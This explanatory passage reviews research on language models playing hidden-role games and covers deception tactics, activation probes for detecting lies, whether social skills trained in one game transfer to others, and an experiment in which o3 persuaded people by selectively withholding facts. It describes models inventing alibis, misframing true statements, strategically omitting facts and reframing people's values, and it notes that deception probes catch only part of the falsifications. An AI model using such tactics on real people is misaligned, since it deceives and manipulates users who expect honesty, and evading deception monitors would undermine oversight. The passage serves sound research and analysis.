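In another of Patel's games, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. One good player was the Saint, whose execution immediately loses the game for the good team. The Saint had helped the village identify the real Demon. But one minion could become the new Demon if the old one died, and she realized that the village would have no way of knowing it had happened.

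She joined the calls to execute the Demon, but proposed that if the game went on, the village should execute the supposed Saint next. The good players expected the game to end if they killed the Demon. If it continued, they would conclude that they had executed an innocent player and that the Saint had misled them. The Saint was so sure he was right about the Demon that he accepted the deal. The Demon then used his last words to tell the village that when the game didn't end, they should remember who had lied.

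The minion had to keep track of several beliefs at once. She knew that the Saint was right about the Demon but didn't know about her power, and that the village would misread what happened after the execution. She also got the Saint to accept the conclusion before the misleading evidence arrived.

Patel says the games also show the models' limits in reasoning and in planning over many turns, and the good teams' errors in these two games fit that description. One team took a single confirmed accusation as proof of honesty, and a member of the other agreed to a test without considering that the Demon's role might pass to someone else. Both teams consisted of Claude models, which is consistent with Blanco's report that OpenAI's models were more skeptical of isolated evidence.

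Patel chose these games because the evil team's play impressed him, so they don't show how often models play like this. Each evil team consisted of copies of one model, which probably made it easier to coordinate. When an Astra minion proposes a sacrifice, the Demon is also Astra and is likely to favor the plan for the same reasons. A team of different models might find it harder to agree on such a plan.

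### Vague talk, lies and misleading truths

The most detailed count of how models deceive comes from Among Us, a hidden-role game set on a spaceship. Crewmates try to finish their tasks while a few impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject. The impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games between agents that all used Llama 3.2, and had Gemini sort the messages into three kinds of deception. *Falsification* is stating something false, such as "I was in Medbay the whole time" when the player was in Electrical after a kill. *Concealment* is leaving out a relevant fact, such as a nearby killing. *Equivocation* is vague language that misleads without being strictly false, such as "I was near Storage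 earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

Milkowski and Weninger found that equivocation made up 91.2% of the messages they counted as deceptive, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. Gemini could not classify the other 6%. They suggest that safety training discourages models from stating outright falsehoods but does much less to discourage vagueness.

The 91.2% figure is probably too high. The researchers describe four labels, one for each kind of deception and one for messages that are incomplete or impossible to interpret, but none for honest messages. They also compare how often impostors and crewmates used each kind of deception, though crewmates have little to hide. If Gemini had to give an honest but vague remark one of these labels, it most likely chose equivocation. In a separate analysis, Gemini classified 98% of all messages as directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical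 next." Such a proposal is neither true nor false, so it doesn't fit well under any kind of deception.

Impostors in a later study did tell outright lies. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us in Minecraft, where agents see the world in 3D and deceive through movement as well as speech. Of the 12 verbal tactics they identified, eight were kinds of falsification, such as inventing an alibi, and only two were kinds of equivocation. These counts don't show how often impostors used each tactic, but some of the most successful models relied heavily on falsification.

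The two studies are hard to compare because their definitions and agents differ. Ahn and colleagues count hedged or restrained speech as concealment, while Milkowski and Weninger count hedging as equivocation. In some of the Minecraft games, the prompt gave impostors worked examples of deceptive tactics, which might well have encouraged them to invent alibis. Llama 3.2 may also have been worse at inventing them. The finding that models prefer vagueness to lies is therefore weak evidence about models in general.

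Deceptive talk didn't clearly help Llama win. None of the three kinds of deception predicted the winner, and their mix was similar in games won and lost. Equivocation rose with the number of players ejected (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But a game with more ejections usually has more meetings, and each meeting gives every surviving player three more chances to speak. The correlation could therefore appear even if pressure had no effect on what the agents said.

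In Minecraft, impostors' actions mattered more than their words. Ahn and colleagues list 11 non-verbal tactics that a study of messages alone would miss, such as pretending to do a task, waiting to kill until there are no witnesses, and reporting the body of one's own victim. The tactics that most clearly separated the more successful models from the less successful ones involved acting like an ordinary crewmate.

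*Putting the Con in Context* points out that a deceptive player can make true statements and an honest player can make false ones, so the truth of a single message is an unreliable sign of deception. Saad and colleagues assign evil players in Avalon tactics that include misframing, which puts accurate information in a misleading context, and strategic omission, which arranges true facts so that the listener fills a gap with something false. Harper's accusation of Alex was misframing, since it was accurate but gave a false impression of how Harper knew.

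### Reading deception from activations

Researchers can also look for signs of deception inside a model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns these numbers into a probability:

$$P(\text{deceptive})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ gives a weight to each of them, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to examples they have already labeled as honest or deceptive, then apply the probe to new text.

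In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained probes to detect dishonesty and tested them on a text version of the game. The training data consisted of simple factual questions that followed an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest model. These questions were unrelated to the game, and the game prompts gave the agents their objectives without telling them to lie. The researchers say in their online summary that the probes generalized very well to the game. This suggests that the model represents dishonesty similarly whether it is following an instruction to lie or lying to avoid ejection.

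A probe could also succeed by detecting that an agent is an impostor rather than that it is lying. An impostor's role is in its prompt, and its activations may reflect that role even when it is telling the truth. Comparing only impostors with crewmates can't rule this out, so it would be more informative to compare true and false statements by the same impostor.

Probes can look more useful than they are because researchers often measure them with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. *AgentDecept* (2026), which studies agents using software tools outside games, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for falsification. But with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and with one that flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%. With concealment and equivocation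 included, detection at the 2% threshold fell to 35.9%.

The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, which the researchers had given the transcripts to read. The probe therefore detected how one model represents another's apparent falsehoods, which may not reveal what the other model believed. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses training data that includes statements from Among Us. It deliberately targets statements that a model believes to be false and leaves out misleading truths. A probe of that kind might detect Harper's claim to be the Investigator, but it isn't designed to detect the true accusation that made the good team believe that claim.

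### Strong deceivers or weak detectors?

If the evil team wins most of its games, it may be good at deceiving, its opponents may be bad at detecting deception, or the rules may favor it. A simple model of the game separates these explanations. When model $A$ plays evil against model $B$, write the log-odds that evil wins as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=d_A-s_B+c,$$

where $d_A$ is $A$'s skill on the evil side, $s_B$ is $B$'s skill on the good side, and $c$ is the advantage that the rules give to evil.

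If every player is a copy of the same model, the win rate depends on $d_A-s_A+c$ and can't be used to separate the three terms. Suppose evil wins 70% of games between copies of model X and 50% of games between copies of model Y. X could be a better deceiver than Y or a worse detector. Having each model play evil against the same third model would show which. If each wins 55% of those games, they are equally good at playing evil, and evil won more often among copies of X because X is easier to fool than Y.

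Swapping sides solves a different problem. If X plays evil against Y, and then Y plays evil against X, the difference between the two log-odds is

$$(d_X-s_Y+c)-(d_Y-s_X+c)=(d_X+s_X)-(d_Y+s_Y).$$

When two models play each other and then swap sides, the advantage from the rules cancels out, so the comparison is fair. But the result combines each model's skill on both sides, so it can't show which model is the better deceiver. Finding that out also requires a range of opponents and separate results for each side.

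Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, has models play each pairing twice with the sides reversed and lists each model's win rate as good and as evil. By the spring of 2026, the good team had won 790 of 1,322 games, or 60%, so a 50% win rate is above average when a model plays evil and below average when it plays good.

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Games per side |
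|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 | 88% | 58% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1636 | 68% | 42% | 31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1227 | 13% | 37% | 30 |

Kimi and MiMo have nearly the same rating, but Kimi did better as evil and MiMo did better as good. DeepSeek V3.2 was close to average as evil but the worst of all 25 models as good. With so few games, the gap between Kimi and MiMo as evil could be chance, but DeepSeek's weakness as good is too large to be chance. Because of that weakness, evil would probably win often if copies of DeepSeek played each other, so a high win rate for evil in those games wouldn't show that DeepSeek is especially good at deception.

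Team sizes can affect who wins as much as the players do. Milkowski and Weninger found that impostors won much more often than the crew overall and that adding impostors sharply reduced the crew's chances, while the amount of talk had little effect. Three impostors facing five crewmates need to eliminate only two of them to equal the crew in number, whereas one impostor facing six crewmates needs to eliminate five.

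An evil team can win without deceiving anyone. In the Minecraft games, the impostors also win if time runs out. When Ahn and colleagues limited impostors to what they could see from where they stood, the impostors killed nobody in ten games but still won one because time ran out. Changing the agents' memory, planning and prompts also shifted win rates with the same underlying model, so a result for "GPT-4.1-mini as impostor" partly reflects the software around the model.

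Studies differ on whether deception and detection improve together. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's summary of *Among Us* suggests that frontier models win more because they deceive better, not because they detect deception better. Blanco reports that OpenAI's models had an advantage in Clocktower when they played on the good team. Ahn and colleagues found that models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates. These findings may not conflict, because the three studies used different games and models, and in all three the researchers inferred skill largely from who won.

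Some designs measure deception more directly. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a hidden-role game in which players choose whether to be honest "cooperators" or secret "defectors." This let the researchers measure separately how often a model chooses to deceive, how well it deceives, and how accurately it accuses others. They also set the rewards so that neither role was the obvious choice. Even five honest players have about a 9% chance of drawing and playing enough harmful cards to look like sabotage, so a defector can plausibly blame bad luck.

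Mirakhor (2026) asks whether models deceive other players or win by other means. In AmongUs-X, a benchmark covering 21 model families and more than 8,700 games, agents report their beliefs at fixed points during meetings, so researchers can check whether suspicion of an impostor falls after it speaks. If suspicion falls, the impostor has probably misled the crew, even if it goes on to lose. If suspicion does not change and the impostor still wins, it must have won some other way, such as through a well-timed kill or a divided vote.

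## Do social skills trained in one game carry over to other games?

Training on a few hidden-role games can make a language model better at similar games it has never played. The improvement is much smaller than in the games the model trained on and varies a lot between training runs. There is little sign that it extends to other kinds of social games, such as those where players bluff about hidden dice.

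Researchers like to train models on games because the rules determine who wins. Reinforcement learning requires scoring a model's behavior thousands of times, and for ordinary conversations researchers often use another language model as the judge. Such judges are unreliable. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on pairs of replies in 152 invented social situations. A human annotator agreed with the experts 84% of the time, while four language models agreed only 43% to 45% of the time.

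A model can win more often without learning skills that carry over to other games. It may learn conventions that work only with partners trained the same way, as DORA did in Diplomacy. It may also learn to exploit a particular opponent's weakness, such as the imitation agents' tendency to trust talkative players. To test for transfer, researchers therefore need to change both the game and the opponent.

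### Three games for training, three for testing

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three hidden-role games and tested it on three others.

| Game | Used for | Hidden side |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two wolves among six players |
| Undercover | Training | Two players whose secret word differs slightly from the word the other four share |
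| Insider | Training | One player who already knows the word the group is trying to guess |
| Spyfall | Testing | One player who doesn't know the location the other three share |
| Resistance | Testing | Two spies who can sabotage missions, as in Avalon |
| Chameleon | Testing | One player who doesn't know the secret word but has to give a clue to it |

The model first learned to imitate the winning side's turns in 292 games played by three stronger models. It then learned by reinforcement from one seat at the table. Frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B, a larger model, played the other team. The researchers had it play each starting deal eight times and scored game $k$ by comparing it with the other seven:

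$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{s},$$

where $r_k$ is the result of that game, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all eight results. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the model wins two games out of eight, each win scores +1.73 and each loss −0.58. Training then makes everything the model did in the winning games more likely and everything it did in the losing games less likely, even if a particular message made no difference to the result.

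Before training, Qwen3-4B won 33% of games against Gemma on the three training games and 39% on the three unseen ones. The table shows its results after training, including those against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not faced in training. Each figure covers 360 games in which the trained model controlled every player on its team.

| Games | Opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
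|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Gemma-3-27B | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| Unseen | Gemma-3-27B | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| Trained | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 46.4% | 57.2% |
| Unseen | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 31.9% | 37.5% |

Imitation hardly helped in the unseen games, so nearly all the transfer came from reinforcement learning. The strictest test changed both the game and the opponent, and the gain was 5.6 percentage points, or about 20 more wins in 360 games (p = 0.045).

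The 54.4% is probably too optimistic, because He and colleagues chose to report the point in training where the model did best on the unseen games. When they repeated the training, the second model reached 51.4% on those games early on but had fallen to 38.1% by the same point, slightly below where it started. They also trained ten more models with half as many games per update, and all ten finished above the imitation-trained model on the unseen games, averaging 45.8%. A typical gain is therefore probably closer to 6 points than to 15.

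### What the model learned

The model's skill at finding hidden players carried over to a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, but its skill at hiding did not. Across all six games, its win rate on the majority side rose by about 16 points against both Gemma and Qwen. On the hidden side, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen. The model seems to have learned how to deceive Gemma in particular rather than a general skill at deception.

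The majority side's votes are better evidence of how well it reads other players than its wins are. In the unseen games where players vote on suspects, the share of votes cast against a hidden player rose from 47% to 64%. Better coordination alone can't explain this, because players who all copy a randomly chosen teammate are right no more often, on average, than players who vote independently. Someone on the team must have made better accusations, unless the team's new way of talking made the hidden player easier to spot.

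The model also learned to repeat earlier speeches, which looks more like a convention than a general skill. Near-copies rose from 19% to 43% of what it said. In one game of Werewolves, the seer said that two players were pushing to target Shirley and that this was suspicious. The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a wolf. This works well when the first speaker is a real seer and every teammate is the same model, but He and colleagues did not test whether unfamiliar teammates would follow the convention.

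Another 60 training updates raised the model's win rate to 85.6% on the games it was practicing but lowered it to 44.7% on the unseen ones, a loss of about 35 wins. Wins fell by 43 in two roles, partly offset by gains in others. As spies in Resistance, the model won 27 of 60 games instead of 52, partly because it stopped sabotaging many of its missions. As the Chameleon, it won 40 instead of 58. A Chameleon who gets caught can still win by naming the secret word, but the model, which in one game guessed its own clue, now did this only 37% of the time, down from 92%.

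These two roles had also accounted for much of the earlier success. At its peak, the model won 110 of 120 unseen games in them and about 86 of the other 240. Its average on unseen games therefore depended heavily on whether it kept doing a few simple things, such as playing a fail card when it was a spy.

### When winning is too vague a lesson

Rewarding only wins gave He and colleagues large gains on the training games, but this doesn't always work. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried it on six hidden-role games in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They trained one player at a time, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Avalon, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. In Werewolf, it peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38, and in Spyfall it stayed fairly flat. Only Secret Hitler, in which players elect governments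 and pass policies, gave consistently good results, with an average of about 0.61.

These results concern whether a model can learn a game from wins and losses, which has to happen before any skills can transfer. Zhang and colleagues blame the reward, since a win or a loss gives little information about which messages or votes were good.

Their experiment with Avalon's Assassin supports this explanation. When they kept the trained player in one role, the Assassin improved steadily from wins and losses alone, but Merlin, the ordinary good players and the other evil players did not. The Assassin's reward depends largely on a single guess at Merlin's identity. The trained Assassin also learned to say very little before making that guess.

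To train models more directly to read other players, Zhang and colleagues rewarded them for naming hidden roles from a partial transcript. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at sorting Avalon players into good and evil rose from about 55%, below the 60% that calling everyone good would score in a five-player game, to 78%. In Werewolf, its score for identifying the wolves rose from about 0.46 to 0.65. The gains were largest late in the game, with the score rising from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. This suggests that the model had learned to use accumulated evidence and not just to guess better.

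One of two tests of social influence used a short version of Werewolf, in which the trained model played a Minion, who helps the wolf. The model picked an innocent player and earned a reward if the others voted for that player instead of the wolf. All five models improved, by between 2.1% for Qwen3-4B and 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B. Gains also varied across four training runs of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 7.0% to 26.3%.

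In the other test, Avalon players voted on a proposed team, read a message from the trained model, and voted again. The model's success at getting its target result rose by 10.6% to 21.3%. The test measures influence well because it compares the same players' votes before and after the message. The target was clearer than in the Minion's task, which may explain why the gains were more even.

Trying to influence other players can hurt a model's results if it doesn't read them accurately. Qwen3-4B's win rate on the good side of Werewolf fell from 21% to 12% when it was prompted only to plan how to influence others. When it was also prompted to track hidden roles, its win rate rose to 34%.

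Zhang and colleagues then combined the two skills in a reward for whole games:

$$R=\lambda_{\text{read}}R_{\text{read}}+\lambda_{\text{inf}}R_{\text{inf}}+\lambda_{\text{aux}}R_{\text{aux}}-\text{penalties},$$

where the $\lambda$ values set the weight of each part. $R_{\text{aux}}$ rewards useful events such as voting out an enemy, and the penalties discourage invalid answers and illegal disclosures. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The researchers treat this as an independent check, because winning was not part of the reward. But a village wins by voting out wolves, and the reward paid for exactly that, so the check is less independent than it sounds.

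The trained village won most of its games against new opponents, with win rates between 72% and 96% over 100 games against each of nine models. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that skill at playing the majority side carries over to a new opponent. It doesn't show transfer between games, because training and testing both used nine-player Werewolf.

### Learning the test instead of the skill

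Training a model on theory-of-mind questions can appear to teach it a general skill when it has not. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about what characters in stories and conversations believe. They trained it on seven combinations of three question sets, then tested it on a fourth, OpenToM. The model scored 59.2% on OpenToM before training and between 56.9% and 61.8% afterwards.

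The skill did not even carry over to a different form of question. Training on yes-or-no questions from a set called FANToM raised the model's accuracy on them from 27% to 91.5%. But when asked to list which characters knew something in the same kind of conversation, the model scored 40.9%, slightly less than before training.

A third set, Hi-ToM, has questions about nested beliefs. A first-order question might be where Nathan thinks the beans are, and a third-order question might be where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks they are. Before training, the model did best on the simplest questions, as a person would. After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training.

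*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely explanation. In Hi-ToM, the answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. For the third-order question above, a model can look up where the beans were when Nathan left and ignore Emma and Jack. This rule answers 99% of third- and fourth-order questions correctly.

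Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight question sets they checked, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training. The other four, including OpenToM, had none. Sarangi and Salam's result is therefore good evidence that training on flawed questions fails to transfer, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't teach a general theory of mind. Zhong and colleagues report that when they trained 7-billion-parameter models on sets without shortcuts, the gains did extend to unfamiliar sets.

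The published version of Sarangi and Salam's study, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), adds that improvements on unfamiliar tests appeared and disappeared unpredictably during training and did not carry over from one such test to another. These swings, similar to those He and colleagues saw in their unseen games, are a reason to distrust any result from a single point in a single training run.

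### Does skill in one social game predict skill in another?

Another way to look for a general social skill is to check whether the same models do well in different games. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games and compared the models' rankings across games using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Models' rankings in hidden-role games closely matched their rankings in "social strategy" games, where players openly form alliances and vote each other out (correlation 0.88). Their rankings in economic games such as bargaining had almost no relation to their overall rankings (0.04). These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models. The true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.97 in the first case, and from about −0.6 to 0.65 in the second.

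A model's rank in one game could be the opposite of its overall rank. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, came last overall but first in Insider, in the smuggling game Sheriff of Nottingham, and in a game where players try to choose the less popular option. The two sides of one game could also require different skills. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models on the loyal side but only average as a spy.

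Even if scores in Werewolf and Survivor were highly correlated, training a model on Werewolf might not improve its play in Survivor. A more capable model may do better at both games because it follows the rules and remembers the conversation. Hidden-role rankings also correlated strongly (0.81) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

He, Zhou and Sap tested transfer more directly by having models write strategy guides after playing against themselves. Guides based on the same game raised GPT-5-mini's rating by an average of 51 Elo points (95% interval 16 to 90), mostly because it played the werewolf role better. Guides based on other games lowered its rating by 13 points, though the interval includes zero (−51 to 24), and lowered Qwen3-32B's rating by 45 points (−88 to −7). Advice drawn from one game can evidently be wrong for another, at least when a model has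 to apply it without further practice.

### Why the results differ

The similarity of the games probably explains much of the transfer. In all six games in He and colleagues' main experiment, a majority and a hidden minority talk and then make a group decision. They also entered their trained models in a tournament of 17 games. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 71 Elo points in hidden-role games, which included the three it had trained on, but did not change significantly in bluffing, social strategy or simple matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two other sizes of the model also improved at bargaining. He and colleagues cite a study by Hua and colleagues that found the same pattern in two-party negotiations, where training in one kind helped most with others with a similar structure.

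The studies may disagree about rewarding wins because they trained their models under different conditions. The model from He and colleagues had already learned from winning play, which raised its win rate on the training games to 57%. It also played 288 matches per update, divided among three games, so a habit that helped in only one game was less useful. Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly and trained on each game separately. When a model starts out playing badly, more of its wins are accidental and therefore less informative. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation is a guess.

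Larger models have not consistently generalized better. The models from He and colleagues with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters gained 4, 15 and 7 points on the unseen games, though the 15-point gain came from the run that did unusually well. Sarangi and Salam's model, which failed to generalize, was larger than the first two of these. But even 32 billion parameters is small by the standards of late 2026, and a much larger model might learn more general skills from the same games.

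## How far do game results carry over to people outside games?

Game results are a poor guide to how well a language model can influence people outside games, and they can overestimate or underestimate that ability. Ordinary people are harder to model than game opponents because no rulebook lists their options and goals, but they are often easier to mislead because they don't expect it. In one set of experiments, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 failed a task that required finding out what a listener knew and wanted, but it then persuaded people at least as often as human persuaders did.

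### Ordinary life compared with a game

The table shows how the main differences probably affect someone who is trying to model or mislead another person.

| In a game | Outside games | Modeling a person | Misleading a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules list the possible actions | People can do things nobody has thought of | Harder | Harder to plan |
| The rules set each side's goal | Goals are unclear and can change | Harder | Easier |
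| Players expect lies | People usually assume honesty | Easier | Easier |
| Hidden facts come out at the end | The truth may never come out | Harder | Easier |
| Little is at stake | Money, health or a job may be at stake | No clear effect | Usually harder |
| Players part when the game ends | Relationships last | Easier | Easier at first, harder to keep up |
| Players have to stay and decide | People can leave, wait or check | Harder | Harder |

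CICERO could calculate what Diplomacy players were likely to do because the rules list their possible moves and all seven players want supply centers. Someone deciding whether to leave a job has no such list and may not know what they want, so a model would have much less to base a prediction on. That uncertainty also gives a persuader a chance to change what the person wants. A salesperson can convince a customer who came for a cheap car that safety matters more, whereas no argument will make a villager in Werewolf want the wolves to win.

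Most people who talk to us aren't trying to cheat us, so trusting them is usually sensible. But because cheats are rare, a warning sign adds little to the chance that someone is one. In the earlier Werewolf example, behavior twice as common among wolves as among villagers raised Tom's chance of being a wolf from 1/3 to 1/2. If one caller in a hundred is a fraudster, a sign twice as common among fraudsters as among honest callers raises the chance only to about 2%. People who trust someone also volunteer facts about themselves, which makes them easier to model.

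Werewolf players learn at the end who fooled them, but people outside games may never find out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four versions of the market, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one of these versions and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The agents bargained only with each other, so the experiment doesn't measure how well Claude persuades people, but it shows that people can get a worse deal without noticing.

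Higher stakes probably make most people more careful, though they can also make a frightened person easier to rush. Lasting relationships have mixed effects too. Someone who has known you for years has had more time to learn what you want and earn your trust, but you have also had more time to catch them lying, and they have more to lose if you do. In *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025), students and professional negotiators bargained with a ChatGPT-based buyer. A competitive version of the buyer got better terms, while a collaborative version earned more trust and made people more eager to deal with it again. An exercise that scores only the terms of one deal would miss this difference in trust and eagerness to deal again.

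People can also use shared history to spot an impostor. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had groups of three to five middle school students chat anonymously with an equal number of AI agents impersonating them. The students got better at picking out the AIs with practice, even though the agents' imitations also became more personal. Over time, they relied less on how a message was worded and more on what they knew about each other. But Schumacher and colleagues also cite a study of a more elaborate imitation system in which even close friends and family failed to identify the AI 44% of the time.

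People outside games can also hang up, ask a friend or look something up, so a liar does best with claims that are hard to check. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate with one another in exercises adapted from business school courses, and used another model to identify lies. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% when several terms were open to negotiation, but 46.8% when only the price was. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments about price rest mostly on claims the other side can't verify, such as costs, deadlines and rival offers, but they didn't test this by making the claims checkable.

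### A test of planned persuasion

Psychologists often test theory of mind by asking where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. A child or a model can answer correctly by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without considering what Sally believes. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) wanted to test a more active ability, which they call planning theory of mind. It means planning how to change someone's behavior by using an understanding of how beliefs and desires cause it.

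In the task, a persuader chats with a target who has to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three outcomes. In a scenario about AI policy, for example, these are the safety and control of language models, the speed of development, and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target doesn't know four of the effects and values the outcomes differently from the persuader.

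The researchers designed every game so that telling the target everything would fail. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. If the target learns that A would speed up development, which the target wants, and that C would reduce safety, the target switches to A. If the persuader also mentions that B would speed up development and increase public trust, the target chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the facts about A and C and withhold the two about B.

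In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader has to ask about this or infer it, then work out which facts to disclose.

Moore and colleagues used a different kind of target in each of three experiments. The first used a "rational bot", a program that always chooses the best proposal given its assigned values and what it has learned so far. It believes every fact it hears and answers questions truthfully, but it never volunteers information and ignores flattery, emotion and rhetoric. In the second experiment, the targets were people, and the researchers assigned them values and paid them for choosing accordingly. In the third, people acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Human targets didn't find out until afterward whether the persuader was a person or o3.

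The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
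| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

### Why o3 failed with the bot

Against the bot, o3 did about as well in the hidden condition as it would have by disclosing facts at random. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. A persuader who makes $n$ random disclosures, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

$$P_{\text{win}}=\left(\tfrac79\right)^n\left[1-2\left(\tfrac67\right)^n+\left(\tfrac57\right)^n\right].$$

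The first factor is the chance of never mentioning a harmful fact. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up, given that no harmful fact does.

On average, o3 made 5.3 disclosures per game and won 6% of the time, compared with 7.4% for five random disclosures. People made only 2.5 disclosures per game but won 29% of the time. Two or three random disclosures would win between 2.5% and 5% of the time, so people must have been choosing their facts with some care. They also asked more questions about what the bot knew and wanted, 6.1 per game compared with 4.7 for o3.

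In the revealed condition, where players could see the bot's knowledge and values, o3 did much better than people, so it could work out which facts would change the bot's mind. It struggled either to find out this information for itself or to use what it found. People did no better when they could see the information than when they couldn't, which suggests that their main difficulty was working out which facts would change the bot's mind.

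Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds, whereas o3 relies on associations between situations and responses. Their experiment is strong evidence that o3 couldn't do this task, but much weaker evidence about why. They acknowledge that o3 may instead have had trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what it had learned. The bot was also an odd conversation partner, and it relied on another model, GPT-4o, to classify each message as a question or a disclosure, which could have introduced errors.

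This evidence is also about only one model, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The models of late 2026 are several generations newer, and some minions in the Blood on the Clocktower games kept track of what the village knew and planned around it. Newer models might well do better with the bot.

### Why people were easier to persuade

With human targets, people lost their advantage in the hidden condition. The table shows that o3 did better than human persuaders in that condition in both experiments, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.10 with assigned values and p = 0.58 with people's own values). In the revealed condition, o3 was significantly better in both experiments.

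The samples were small, and the 94% figure represents 17 of 18 games. Moore and colleagues also discarded many games in which the target's first choice didn't fit their values, 182 of 413 in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third. The remaining people were those who followed the task most closely, and they may respond to persuasion differently from the public. When the researchers relaxed this rule in the third experiment, o3's lead over people in the revealed condition remained significant, but the difference between o3's own results in the two conditions was no longer significant.

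More surprisingly, o3 did little to learn about its human targets. In the hidden condition with assigned values, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game and disclosed 4.4 facts, the same indiscriminate approach that had failed with the bot. The researchers calculated that if the bot had heard the same facts, o3 would have succeeded only 2% of the time instead of 51%, and human persuaders 2% instead of 34%.

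This gap likely has several causes. People volunteered information, for instance by asking which option would most benefit the environment, so the persuader had less need to ask questions. That can't explain the whole gap, because if o3 had used this information to pick the right facts, it would have persuaded the bot too. The bot also stuck with its first choice when two proposals looked equally good, while people may have gone along with the persuader in such cases. Persuaders could also change what people cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which reframes the target's values without adding information about the proposals.

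In the second experiment, human targets chose the same proposal the bot would have chosen 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time and a better one 19% of the time. They hardly ever chose a worse one, so much of this persuasion was harmless by the standard of their assigned values. But they seldom found the best proposal. They could earn $1 for each best choice, and their bonuses averaged $0.09. Persuaders had a reason to leave out the facts that would have led targets to the best proposal.

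### Persuasion without modeling the listener

These results separate persuading people from understanding what they believe, two abilities that games tend to combine. A Werewolf player facing suspicious opponents usually has to know what they believe before changing their minds, but a persuader with a cooperative listener can succeed with a confident manner and many plausible arguments. Moore and colleagues point out that other studies have found models more persuasive than people, but the models in those experiments could use well-rehearsed arguments, so the results provide little evidence about whether the models understood their listeners.

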